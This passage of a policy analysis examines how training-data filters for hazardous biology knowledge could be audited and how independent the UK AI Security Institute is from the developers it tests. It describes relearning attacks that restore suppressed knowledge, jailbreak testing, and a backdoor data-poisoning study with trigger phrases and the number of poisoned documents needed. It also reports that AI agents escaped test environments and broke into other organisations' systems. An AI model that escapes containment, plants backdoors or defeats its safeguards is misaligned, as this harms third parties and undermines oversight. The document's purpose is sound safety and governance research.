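Now suppose the second detector's makers trained it on the shared labels, so it also finds 95% of the papers and 20% of the notes. It finds 760 papers and 40 notes, and the filter had caught 722 of those papers and 8 of those notes. The estimated recall becomes 730/800, or 91%. The auditor has overstated recall by 11 points, despite using a separate tool and having specialists read real documents from the corpus. (Both calculations assume that, within each kind of document, the two tools make their mistakes independently.) The second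 detector is useful only if its makers trained it on examples from another source.

### What the trained model adds

Testing the finished model avoids some of this distortion, because a tester can ask about knowledge from any kind of document. But it is hard to tell whether a low score comes from filtering or from later suppression, trained refusals or general weakness.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) shows how far suppression alone can lower a score. One method, RMU, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of chosen topics without changing the original training data. It cut the biology score of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.8% to 32.9%, while the model's general knowledge score fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. The strongly filtered model from O'Brien's team scored 39.9% on the uncorrected biology questions, so someone who compared only the scores would mistake the suppressed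 model for the filtered one.

General weakness is the easiest explanation to rule out, because a weak model also does badly on other subjects. Testers can rule out refusal by measuring the probability that the model assigns to each answer instead of reading what it writes, or by training it a little further, which tends to remove refusals.

Further training also helps distinguish suppression from filtering, since training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but not filtering. A tester who sees a score jump after training on unrelated text has good evidence that the knowledge was already in the weights. If the score rises only slowly, and only with biology text, filtering is more likely.

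However, how quickly a model relearns suppressed knowledge is hard to interpret without a reference point. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), enough retraining restored the knowledge whichever suppression method was used, but the time this took varied by method. The paper compared the suppressed models with models that had never trained on the material. An auditor would want the same comparison, but a developer may not have such a model.

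They also found that recovery depended heavily on the attack. Recovery was negligible when each training step changed the weights very little, and much weaker when the attacker used indirect substitutes for the removed text. An auditor without the removed documents might therefore see slow recovery only because the attack was poor.

A filtered model can also recover quickly with further training. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2, a genome model whose training data excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. They trained it on all but one species of a viral genus and tested it on the missing species. Within 50 steps, or about 43 minutes of processor time, it predicted those sequences about as well as harmless ones from its original training data. Recovery was much harder across wider evolutionary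 gaps. In one viral family, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement on a genus the team had held back.

A filtered model can recover some abilities faster than others. In one of the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, performance on influenza A had recovered by the first measurement, while performance on a group consisting mostly of viruses that infect bacteria took at least six times as much computing to recover. Training their largest filtered model on permitted data, in this case mutation measurements from non-viral proteins, closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. Language models may behave differently from these protein models, but a rising score after training on permitted data does not prove that the developer skipped the filter.

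Slow recovery does not prove that a developer filtered its training data. Rosati and colleagues showed that rewriting an unfiltered model's weights can also slow its relearning. In a much smaller language model, they found that material took longer to recover if the model had learned it early in training.

Some methods are designed to slow the recovery of suppressed knowledge. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* combined ordinary suppression with a technique that makes relearning harder. After an attack with 60 samples, the combination scored 0.64 on the paper's measure of how well the knowledge stayed suppressed, compared with 0.37 for suppression alone. A developer could use such a technique for good reasons, and a tester who saw only the model might conclude that the developer had filtered the training data.

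### The case for an auditor who helped develop the method

People who have built a filter know where to look for problems. O'Brien's team corrected WMDP's questions even though this made its own result look smaller. In this case the co-developers tested their own method more strictly than a hurried outsider might have done with the uncorrected benchmark.

Auditors who have helped build a filter also know which design choices to question. For its weak filter, the team set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, and the paper does not cite a recall measurement to justify that value. An auditor who had made such a choice would know to ask a developer how it picked its threshold and whether anyone had measured how much the filter missed.

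The team's record of publishing failures also counts in its favour. However, the failed attempt to teach models false biology was an optional addition, and reporting it did not weaken the main result. AISI's later protein study is better evidence because it found fault with filtering itself.

Openness is another safeguard, and it let Rosati and colleagues test the study's models themselves. The main corpus was a public collection of web text, so anyone with the full blocklist could also label a random sample and measure recall, which the study did not do.

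In a commercial audit, the developer would keep its corpus, its filter and often its weights secret, and the auditor might be the only outsider ever to examine them. If the audit used a poor test set, nobody else could discover this by repeating the work. Some of AISI's research is also partly closed. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their model weights, the filtered and removed data and the retraining code because they judged that releasing them could help someone misuse the results. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves outsiders with only the written description to check.

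Co-developers' knowledge of a method's weaknesses is a reason to have them advise an audit, but not necessarily to have them decide its outcome. Any auditor can read about the weaknesses that the team has published and interview its members about the rest. Co-developers also can't tell an auditor about weaknesses they never thought of.

Brundage and colleagues, who include Stephen Casper of the filtering study, recommend that auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating those a company has already chosen. The same caution applies when the existing criteria come from the auditor's own research. Brundage and colleagues also want audit criteria protected against gaming, and a public collection such as WMDP's papers offers no such protection. A developer can build its filter from those papers in good faith and then do well on any test that uses them.

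An auditor who already works on a subject can still test it with new materials. Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue helped create WMDP, and both also co-authored and helped design the Evo 2 tests, which used viral sequences and laboratory measurements instead of WMDP's questions. Evo 2's poor predictions about human viruses had previously served as evidence that it knew little about them. Wei and colleagues changed that conclusion when they found that simple statistical models could extract useful predictions from Evo 2's internal activations without retraining it.

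### Which argument holds for each claim

Co-development gives AISI little advantage on the definition of hazardous text, because O'Brien's team adopted WMDP's definition without testing it. The self-review threat is real but limited, because the team called the material a harmless proxy, so AISI hasn't committed itself to the view that WMDP describes what a developer should remove. It would do so if it used the proxy definition in an audit. As a government institute, it can avoid this by having biosecurity specialists who took no part in the study write a new definition, using secret information where necessary.

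The argument about shared materials applies fully to the claim that the filter finds the text that fits the definition. To test that claim, an auditor needs test documents from outside WMDP and a sample of the text that the filter kept. Co-developers can suggest what the filter is likely to miss, such as documents that express hazardous knowledge in ordinary words, but other people should choose and label the test documents. These precautions matter just as much for a private auditor.

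An auditor would check whether the developer ran the filter on the right corpus mainly by examining records. AISI has no obvious stake in whether a company's logs are accurate, and experience with a training pipeline helps in reading them. The obstacles are limited access and unsolved technical problems. *ExclaveFL* (2024) describes verifying claims about training as an open challenge even for someone who has the code and data, and as impossible for someone who can only query the model.

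*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a partial solution called Proof-of-Training-Data, a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the random seed for training, which makes it harder to invent a false training history afterwards. Another relies on a model temporarily fitting its training examples unusually well, which lets a verifier detect whether a particular document was among them.

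A filter audit has to establish that certain documents were absent from the training data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) illustrates why this is difficult with the example of a developer that trains first on a private collection and then on approved data. Every record of the approved stage could be accurate, so the verifier also has to check the weights that stage started from.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to prove that a developer did not use a given dataset among the problems for future research. It adds that the protocol from Choi and colleagues works only where the data is fully known before training, which rules out reinforcement learning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) discusses cryptographic methods that certify statistical properties of a dataset without revealing its contents. These methods might eventually let a developer prove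 that it ran a particular filter while keeping its corpus secret, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the filter worked well.

Institutes that helped develop a filtering method can help most with testing the claim that a model lacks the filtered knowledge. AISI mainly contributed to the 2025 study by attacking the models, and an audit would need the same skill. Its testers should still write new questions and find retraining text outside WMDP. They should also be careful with the study's central finding, that filtered models relearn slowly, because an auditor who accepts it will tend to take slow relearning as a sign of filtering. The auditor would need the developer's corpus and training records to find out whether filtering was the cause.

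## What British testers see under voluntary agreements, and how access was interrupted in 2026

AISI relies on voluntary access agreements with developers. It has no legal right to test their models or to inspect their corpora or training records. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By April 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had tested over 30 models by then.

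### How AISI tests a model

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, describes four kinds of test. Automated question sets measure how well a model can instruct or coach someone in a subject. Agent tests give the model tools and a long task, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies measure whether people do better at a task with the model's help than with existing tools such as a search engine.

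AISI planned three tiers of testing to fit this work into the short time before a release. Tier 1 consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results suggest a worrying rise in ability over earlier models, AISI moves to Tier 2, another one to two weeks in which staff tailor their methods to the model, devise new attacks and bring in some experts. Tier 3 is for large jumps in ability or worrying results in Tier 2. It adds full expert red teaming and sometimes uplift studies, and can take several weeks. AISI described the scheme as a pilot and an ideal it was still working towards.

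Later tiers test only the models that Tier 1 flags, so they can't catch a dangerous ability that Tier 1 missed. If Tier 1 flags 80% of the models that have some dangerous ability, and Tier 2 confirms 90% of those, the two tiers together catch 72%. Even a perfect Tier 2 would leave the total at 80%. AISI listed false negatives in the lower tiers among its open scientific questions.

The tiers are also in the wrong order for checking a data filter. A low score on hazardous biology in Tier 1 would normally end the testing, because AISI is looking for danger and has found none. But if the developer says it filtered its training data, AISI would have to keep testing after a low score to learn whether the knowledge is missing or only suppressed, and that would probably take the tailored methods of Tier 2.

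AISI staff design the experiments and draft the report before they get the model. Research directors and outside advisers can comment while there is still time to change the plan. AISI compares this to preregistration, the practice of fixing a study's design before collecting the data. The plan covers the risk, the tasks, the scoring and the general form of the conclusions, but not the final prompts and settings, which staff work out once they have the model.

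Plans like these would limit self-review in a filter audit. If the plan sets in advance how quickly a model must relearn hazardous material for its filter to count as a failure, an institute that favours filtering can't relax the standard after seeing the result. But auditors who wrongly assume that slow relearning indicates filtering, or who take all their test documents from WMDP, will write the mistake into the plan. Staff also decide how much effort to put into the prompts, and less effort tends to produce a lower score.

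AISI divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members who see only what their work requires. It also gives each main company and each pre-release test a code name. These rules protect commercial secrets and dangerous findings. The same lists could keep people who worked on a filtering method from auditing it, though AISI presents the lists only as a security measure.

### The access AISI asked for

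In the same account, AISI listed the access that outside evaluators need for good tests:

- a "helpful only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests, as well as the version it will release
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off
- fine-tuning access, meaning a way to train the model further through the developer's own interface
- regular technical discussions with the company's testers about the model's abilities, its safeguards and the results of internal tests

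The list does not include training corpora, filters or training logs.

With this access, AISI could rule out refusals as the cause of a low score and run the relearning tests that help distinguish filtering from suppression. Unlike a program that screens a model's answers, a filter that removed documents before training cannot be switched off for testing, so a helpful-only version from the same pretraining as the public model will lack the same documents. To see what the filter changed, AISI would need a comparable model trained on unfiltered data.

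A fine-tuning interface also leaves the weights on the developer's computers. AISI could send in training text and test the result, but it could not rewrite the weights before training, as Rosati and colleagues did to make a filtered model relearn faster. A government may also not want to send a company the text that would best test a weapons-related filter. AISI asked for guarantees that developers would not log its tests. Such guarantees would reduce this problem, but AISI would still have to trust the developer.

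AISI was also considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier models that closely resemble the one the developer will release. This would give testers more time, but they could miss hazardous text that the developer added late in training. For example, testing a proxy from before a final phase like the one in the 2025 study would not show how well the developer had filtered that phase's data.

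AISI wrote the list early on, and developers may have shown it more since then. It later claimed privileged access to companies' development approaches, which could include how they filter data. The technical discussions could also cover filtering, because AISI asked about the safeguards that developers planned for each model. But a developer's description of its filter is only a claim, and neither statement establishes that AISI has examined a corpus, a filter or a training log.

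The access ministers and journalists described in 2026 was to models and their safeguards. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, from August, describes tests in which AISI gave models internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, the programs that block help with hacking. AISI did this to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so the results are a less direct guide to what ordinary customers could do with them. The tests show that AISI has obtained at least one item on its list, the ability to switch off safeguards.

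### Verifier and partner

In its account of the first year, AISI gave several reasons for having outside evaluators, including two that are in tension. Evaluators can verify companies' claims, and AISI said their independence and lack of conflicts of interest give them legitimacy in doing so. They can also act as a "constructive partner" to developers, whose safeguards improve with feedback. AISI still does both, and it also does research with some of the companies it tests.

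AISI added that the science was too young for independent evaluations to serve as certification, which it defined as confident assurance that a system is safe. That caution is reasonable for judging a whole system, but it applies less to a narrow claim about filtering, because an auditor can compare a corpus's hash with the training logs without a mature science of model testing. AISI could therefore verify some claims about how developers made their models while still refusing to certify the models.

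The two roles overlap in one of AISI's safeguard tests. Red-teamers record how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement, reports that this time rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

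The time testers take to find a jailbreak depends on their skill and what they learned from earlier models. If the same people tested both generations, the improvement is more impressive because they had more experience the second time. But AISI may have helped to cause the improvement it measured. The department says that AISI works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, and Narayan told Parliament that it suggests mitigations. If AISI tests a fix it suggested, it is partly reviewing its own advice. Whether a jailbreak works is fairly objective, but a tester who wanted the fix to look good could search less thoroughly for one.

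A jailbreak test shows little about a data filter, because it measures how hard it is to get a model to use knowledge it already has.

### Who decides what AISI publishes

AISI can publish findings about a named model, and do so quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, which it had decided not to release publicly. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that Anthropic had given AISI early access. According to Farrell's *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), AISI published its test results within six days of the announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

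Two days after AISI published its results, two ministers responded by warning British companies that new models were becoming able to do work that had needed rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). People outside AISI were therefore already relying on its findings, even though it offers no certification.

But AISI's finding agreed with what Anthropic had said about its own model, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a developer disputed a result. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic could see or change the text before publication. By early September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, AISI had since published a report that was less comfortable for the company, on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5. Anthropic had already admitted that its agents had escaped test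 environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

AISI may also keep results from developers. In its first-year account, it said it was still working out how to tell them about findings that might affect national security, and it did not want to reveal its full testing methods. Ministers also have some influence over what it publishes. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the risks of AI. A published filter audit could therefore reflect decisions by the developer and ministers as well as the auditors.

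### The American orders of June 2026

In early June the White House issued an executive order asking developers to show certain advanced models to the US government first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as a voluntary but exclusive preview, ahead of any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models are covered. The preview can last up to 30 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

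The order can leave AISI too little time to test a model before release, though it need not prevent testing altogether. Tier 1 alone takes one to two weeks. If a developer released a covered model publicly on the day the American preview ended, AISI would have no time for even the quickest tests. AISI's pre-release testing of such models therefore depends on how long developers are willing to wait before release.

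On 12 June, ten days after that order, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) says that the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide within hours. A defined group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted all the controls on 30 June.

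AISI had already done its pre-release tests. Four days into the suspension, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the directive showed that the US government could cut off foreign access to an American model overnight, whatever the developer wanted.

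### September: one confirmed refusal and several reported ones

Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had not submitted it to AISI for testing, although American testing organisations had received it. ITPro described this as the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

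AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a September letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He was writing to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, and added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release.

The passages newspapers quoted from the letter do not explain why Anthropic excluded foreign organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the company as saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. A Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit says that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

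On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give their new models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says the request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that neither company had confirmed it before publication.

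The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Politico had two unnamed sources for the request, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. The official said the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Mint, the White House wanted to secure American systems and review the models before partners received them.

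If that policy applied to every model, AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra need explaining. American testers may have finished with Astra before AISI received it, in which case the official's account and de Zoete's are both correct. Or the White House may have applied the policy unevenly. Mint's article suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to comply with the request, but the public statements quoted from Anthropic and AISI don't establish this.

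De Zoete also played down the importance of any single model. He wrote that AISI's relationships let it test a range of models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". Missing one release matters less if the aim is to track what the most advanced systems can do, because competing models often have similar abilities. That reasoning doesn't apply to filter audits, because each developer chooses its own corpus and filter. Checking OpenAI's would reveal nothing about Anthropic's.

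Byrne's committee also had trouble with access, in its case to AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complains that the committee asked in July to meet AISI, received no confirmation until that week, and was then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. The letter does not mention Mythos 5.1. But much of AISI's work is confidential, so Parliament is one of the few outside bodies that can question how AISI does it.

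### October: access "retained"

On 12 October Narayan announced in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had spent several weeks working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. NDTV Profit called this the reversal of a US policy and credited the Telegraph with first reporting the change.

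Narayan's use of "retain" fits the government's public position. According to The Indian Express, ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The newspaper also noted that the announcement did not name all the models under test. The only model named was from Google, whereas the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The speech therefore did not make clear whether AISI had tested Opus 5.5 and the two smaller GPT-6 models before their launch, or had ever received Mythos 5.1.

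According to on-the-record accounts, AISI missed one model. If the unnamed sources are right, American officials also held back at least three more, and the restriction lasted about three weeks after the launches of 22 September. Narayan did not promise that the new arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

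### Dependence on developers and on Washington

In 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, at about the same time as AISI published an awkward account of Mythos 5. The timing could look suspicious because AISI depends on developers' goodwill. It proves nothing by itself, and the exclusion of every organisation outside the United States points to a cause other than retaliation. But outsiders can't see how the access agreements work in practice, so they can't easily tell a general restriction from a punishment. AISI therefore looks less independent, even if it has done nothing wrong.

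If the White House was behind the restriction, AISI would have had a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, and praising Anthropic's models would not have kept them available. AISI might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed American officials, for example by showing that a model they had cleared was dangerous. The accountants' idea of intimidation covers pressure like this, though here it comes from a third party. It would also be harder to remove than pressure from a company, because the British government has many other interests in its relations with the United States.

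AISI has still published unwelcome findings since the autumn. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reports that AISI wrote in the letter Burnham asked it to publish that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is blunt criticism of the whole industry, but AISI's independence would be tested more if it had to criticise one company's filter by name while asking that company for its next model.

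Shortly before the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth*, a report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of such powers among ten gaps in British AI policy. It says that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The report lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as a separate gap. That distinction applies to filtering, because AISI could have guaranteed access to every model and still be unable to inspect a training corpus.

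The committee also points out that most leading models come from companies headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British law could pressure companies that do business in Britain, but it could not release them from an American order like the one of 12 June.

In one respect, an interruption in access would harm a filter audit less than pre-release testing. The corpus used to train a model doesn't change after training, so if the developer keeps it along with the filter and the logs, auditors can still check them after a few weeks' interruption. But if an interruption lasts until a model's release, AISI loses the chance to find dangers before then. After a public launch, AISI could still test the model as an ordinary customer, but Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to approved partners.

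The audit would, however, need more sensitive material than model testing, which only involves sending a model questions and reading its answers. Officials of a foreign government would have to examine the training corpus, which may be one of the company's most valuable secrets, along with the hazardous documents it filtered out. A US government that objected to foreign testing would probably object to this too. Auditors might reduce the difficulty by working on the developer's premises, though the June directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

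At the end of November, Burnham offered developers AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models and asked them to work with it on new standards. 10 Downing Street said that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards came to cover training data, AISI could be evaluating companies against rules that it had written with their help. The Federation of American Scientists criticised a similar overlap in the American order of June, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards for covered models and decides which models meet them, with no outside check.

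## Research, money and staff shared between the UK institute and the developers it tests

EleutherAI, AISI's partner in the filtering study, gives its models away and has little to lose from an AISI test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have much more to lose, and AISI does research with both while testing their commercial models. AISI also runs a research fund to which Anthropic and OpenAI contribute. If an AISI finding embarrassed one of these companies, AISI could lose a research partner or a donor, as well as access to the company's next model.

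### A joint study of poisoned training data

AISI's closest joint work on pretraining data with a developer it tests is a study of data poisoning, in which someone plants text in a corpus to make the resulting model misbehave. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a particular trigger phrase appears in its prompt. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, so larger models, which train on more text, would take more planted documents to corrupt. The team tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, whatever the model's size.

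Six of the thirteen authors list an affiliation with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, four with AISI and three with Anthropic. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI ran the early experiments that led to the hypothesis. Javier Rando of Anthropic designed and ran the largest experiments, with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly of AISI did most of the rest. Davies and Robert Kirk, also of AISI, led the project.

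Rando's part consisted of 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure. The team measured the effect by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

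Souly found the same pattern when she trained an existing EleutherAI model further, this time with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that developers do after pretraining. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even as clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

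Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues also report in an appendix that the backdoors they planted in pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic acknowledged in its own account that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

The study's result means that recall alone is a misleading measure of a filter meant to catch poisoned text. A filter that removes 99% of the poisoned documents still fails if the remaining 1% is a few hundred documents, so an auditor would need to estimate how many are left. The study didn't test whether the same is true of hazardous knowledge.

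The finding is unwelcome for developers because it implies that outsiders can corrupt their training data more easily than they had assumed. But it isn't bad news about Anthropic in particular. The fine-tuning experiments attacked models from Meta and OpenAI and none from Anthropic. A simple explanation is that anyone can download Meta's Llama models and OpenAI offered fine-tuning through a public interface. Still, the paper offers little evidence of how AISI would handle an unwelcome result about Anthropic's model, Claude.

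Outsiders would also find the study hard to repeat. The team held back code and data that might help attackers. It used public supercomputers in Birmingham and Bristol for at least some of the work, but readers can't tell from the acknowledgements which machines trained the 72 models.

AISI announced the results of the poisoning study in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* on 9 October 2025. Seven weeks later it published results from alignment tests on three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. These tests check whether a model acts as its users intend. AISI lists both publications under "Red Team" on its website, which suggests that it does not keep joint research and testing in separate departments, though it doesn't prove that the same people did both. Anthropic says that its partner in the poisoning study was AISI's Safeguards team, and AISI describes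 its safeguards research as measuring how well current safety features prevent misuse.

Yarin Gal, of AISI and the University of Oxford, advised on both the filtering study and the poisoning study. If he worked on an AISI audit of Anthropic's filter, he would be judging a method he had helped to study, used by a company whose staff are his co-authors. The accountants' code calls the second problem familiarity, the risk that a close relationship makes an assessor too sympathetic. AISI could deal with it by keeping a few people off the audit, which would be much easier than removing the influence of an institute-wide partnership.

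### The memorandum with Google DeepMind

In December 2025 the British government and Google DeepMind agreed on a partnership. Their *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) lasts 36 months, so it was in force when AISI tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. It is voluntary, has no legal force and creates no financial commitments.

Under the memorandum, Google DeepMind is to exchange more technical information with AISI on subjects such as signs of accelerating AI progress. The two are also to do joint research, "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models".

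Most of the other provisions concern the use of Google's products and expertise. The company will explore a version of its Gemini models for government departments, seek to develop another based on England's national curriculum, and give British scientists priority access to its research tools. The minister who signed the memorandum headed AISI's parent department. Google had also committed £5 billion to Britain earlier that year (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). A damaging report on Gemini could therefore embarrass the department, which had agreed to work with Google DeepMind on bringing AI into public services.

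The memorandum's conflict-of-interest clause covers only government purchasing. The parties say they don't intend to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in future procurements, and that taking part will neither help nor harm Google when it competes for contracts. The memorandum has no equivalent promise about AISI's tests. The omission is odd, because the drafters clearly understood that a close relationship could distort a later decision about the same company.

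The published text is also vague about the research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, by William Isaac and Owen Larter of Google DeepMind (2025), lists shared access to proprietary models, data and ideas, joint publications and technical discussions. It names three research subjects: monitoring a model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering), the social and emotional effects of AI, and its effects on the economy. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* refers to a "research MOU" and names only chain-of-thought monitoring and economic effects as initial subjects. The government's memorandum doesn't mention joint publications, and its only terms on shared data concern privacy law, so any detailed terms are probably in another document.

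Chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the three subjects, could lead to the same problem more directly than data filtering, which is not among them. If AISI and Google DeepMind develop a monitoring technique together and the company uses it as a safeguard in Gemini, AISI would be testing a technique it helped invent, in its partner's product. The filtering study would lead to this situation only if a developer adopted the published method.

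Kahn asked Isaac whether the partnership might affect AISI's objectivity. Isaac didn't answer directly. He said that the research agreement created "a separate kind of relationship from other points of interaction" and concerned future questions rather than present models, and that the researchers would publish their results for anyone to review. He added that neither side would pay the other and that both would contribute staff and research resources.

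Other scientists can check the published research, but not AISI's confidential model tests. Joint research and priority access to models are also linked. The government's memorandum with Google DeepMind covers both in the same sentence, and the company could hardly end one on bad terms without putting the other at risk.

The shared data might help someone auditing training-data filtering. As a research partner, AISI could perhaps see parts of a training corpus that Google DeepMind would not show an outside evaluator. But the company would decide what to share and for which project, and both parties must agree to a joint publication, neither of which an auditor could accept.

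### Developers' money in the Alignment Project

Developers help fund AISI's work through the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in July 2025 for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund began with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, and the total reached £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. AISI didn't say how much Anthropic, Amazon or Microsoft gave.

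The money goes to outside researchers. AISI received over 800 applications in the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Part of its project tracks where web data comes from and how trustworthy it is, to make a model less likely to pick up undesirable behaviour from human writing. This work is close to data filtering, but AISI's account doesn't show which funder paid for it.

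An auditor paid by a client has a much stronger reason to please that client than the AI Security Institute (AISI) has to please OpenAI. AISI puts its government funding at £66 million a year. OpenAI's contribution equals about 8% of that, and it pays for other people's research, not for AISI's staff or tests. AISI still benefits because a larger fund improves its standing among researchers, and it might want donors to give again. In February it expected to open another funding round that summer, but it later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. While no new round is planned, a donor can do little harm by threatening not to give again.

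Donors could also influence which research gets funded. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant, which the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer, doesn't influence the existing selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that had already been vetted. This is plausible, since OpenAI's contribution became public on the same day as the first 60 awards.

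Anthropic and Amazon had been among the Alignment Project's funders from the start, when the rules allowed funders more influence. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could review and score applications "according to their own criteria", and the final decisions would take those reviews into account. A developer with that right could give low scores to proposals for checking training records. AISI hasn't published the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether any company used the right.

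The rest of the selection process gives better protection. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets it out for applicants:

1. AISI researchers, called research sponsors, review short proposals. AISI takes conflicts of interest into account from this stage on.
2. The sponsors spend about three weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their plans.
3. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the full applications and makes recommendations.
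4. A Selection Board decides.

AISI keeps sponsors off the panel "to avoid advocacy bias", since someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will tend to want it to succeed. The same reasoning applies to a filter audit, where the rule would keep the people who developed the method from deciding whether a company's filter works. AISI already applies this rule to grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, so it would have trouble arguing that the rule is impractical for a safety audit.

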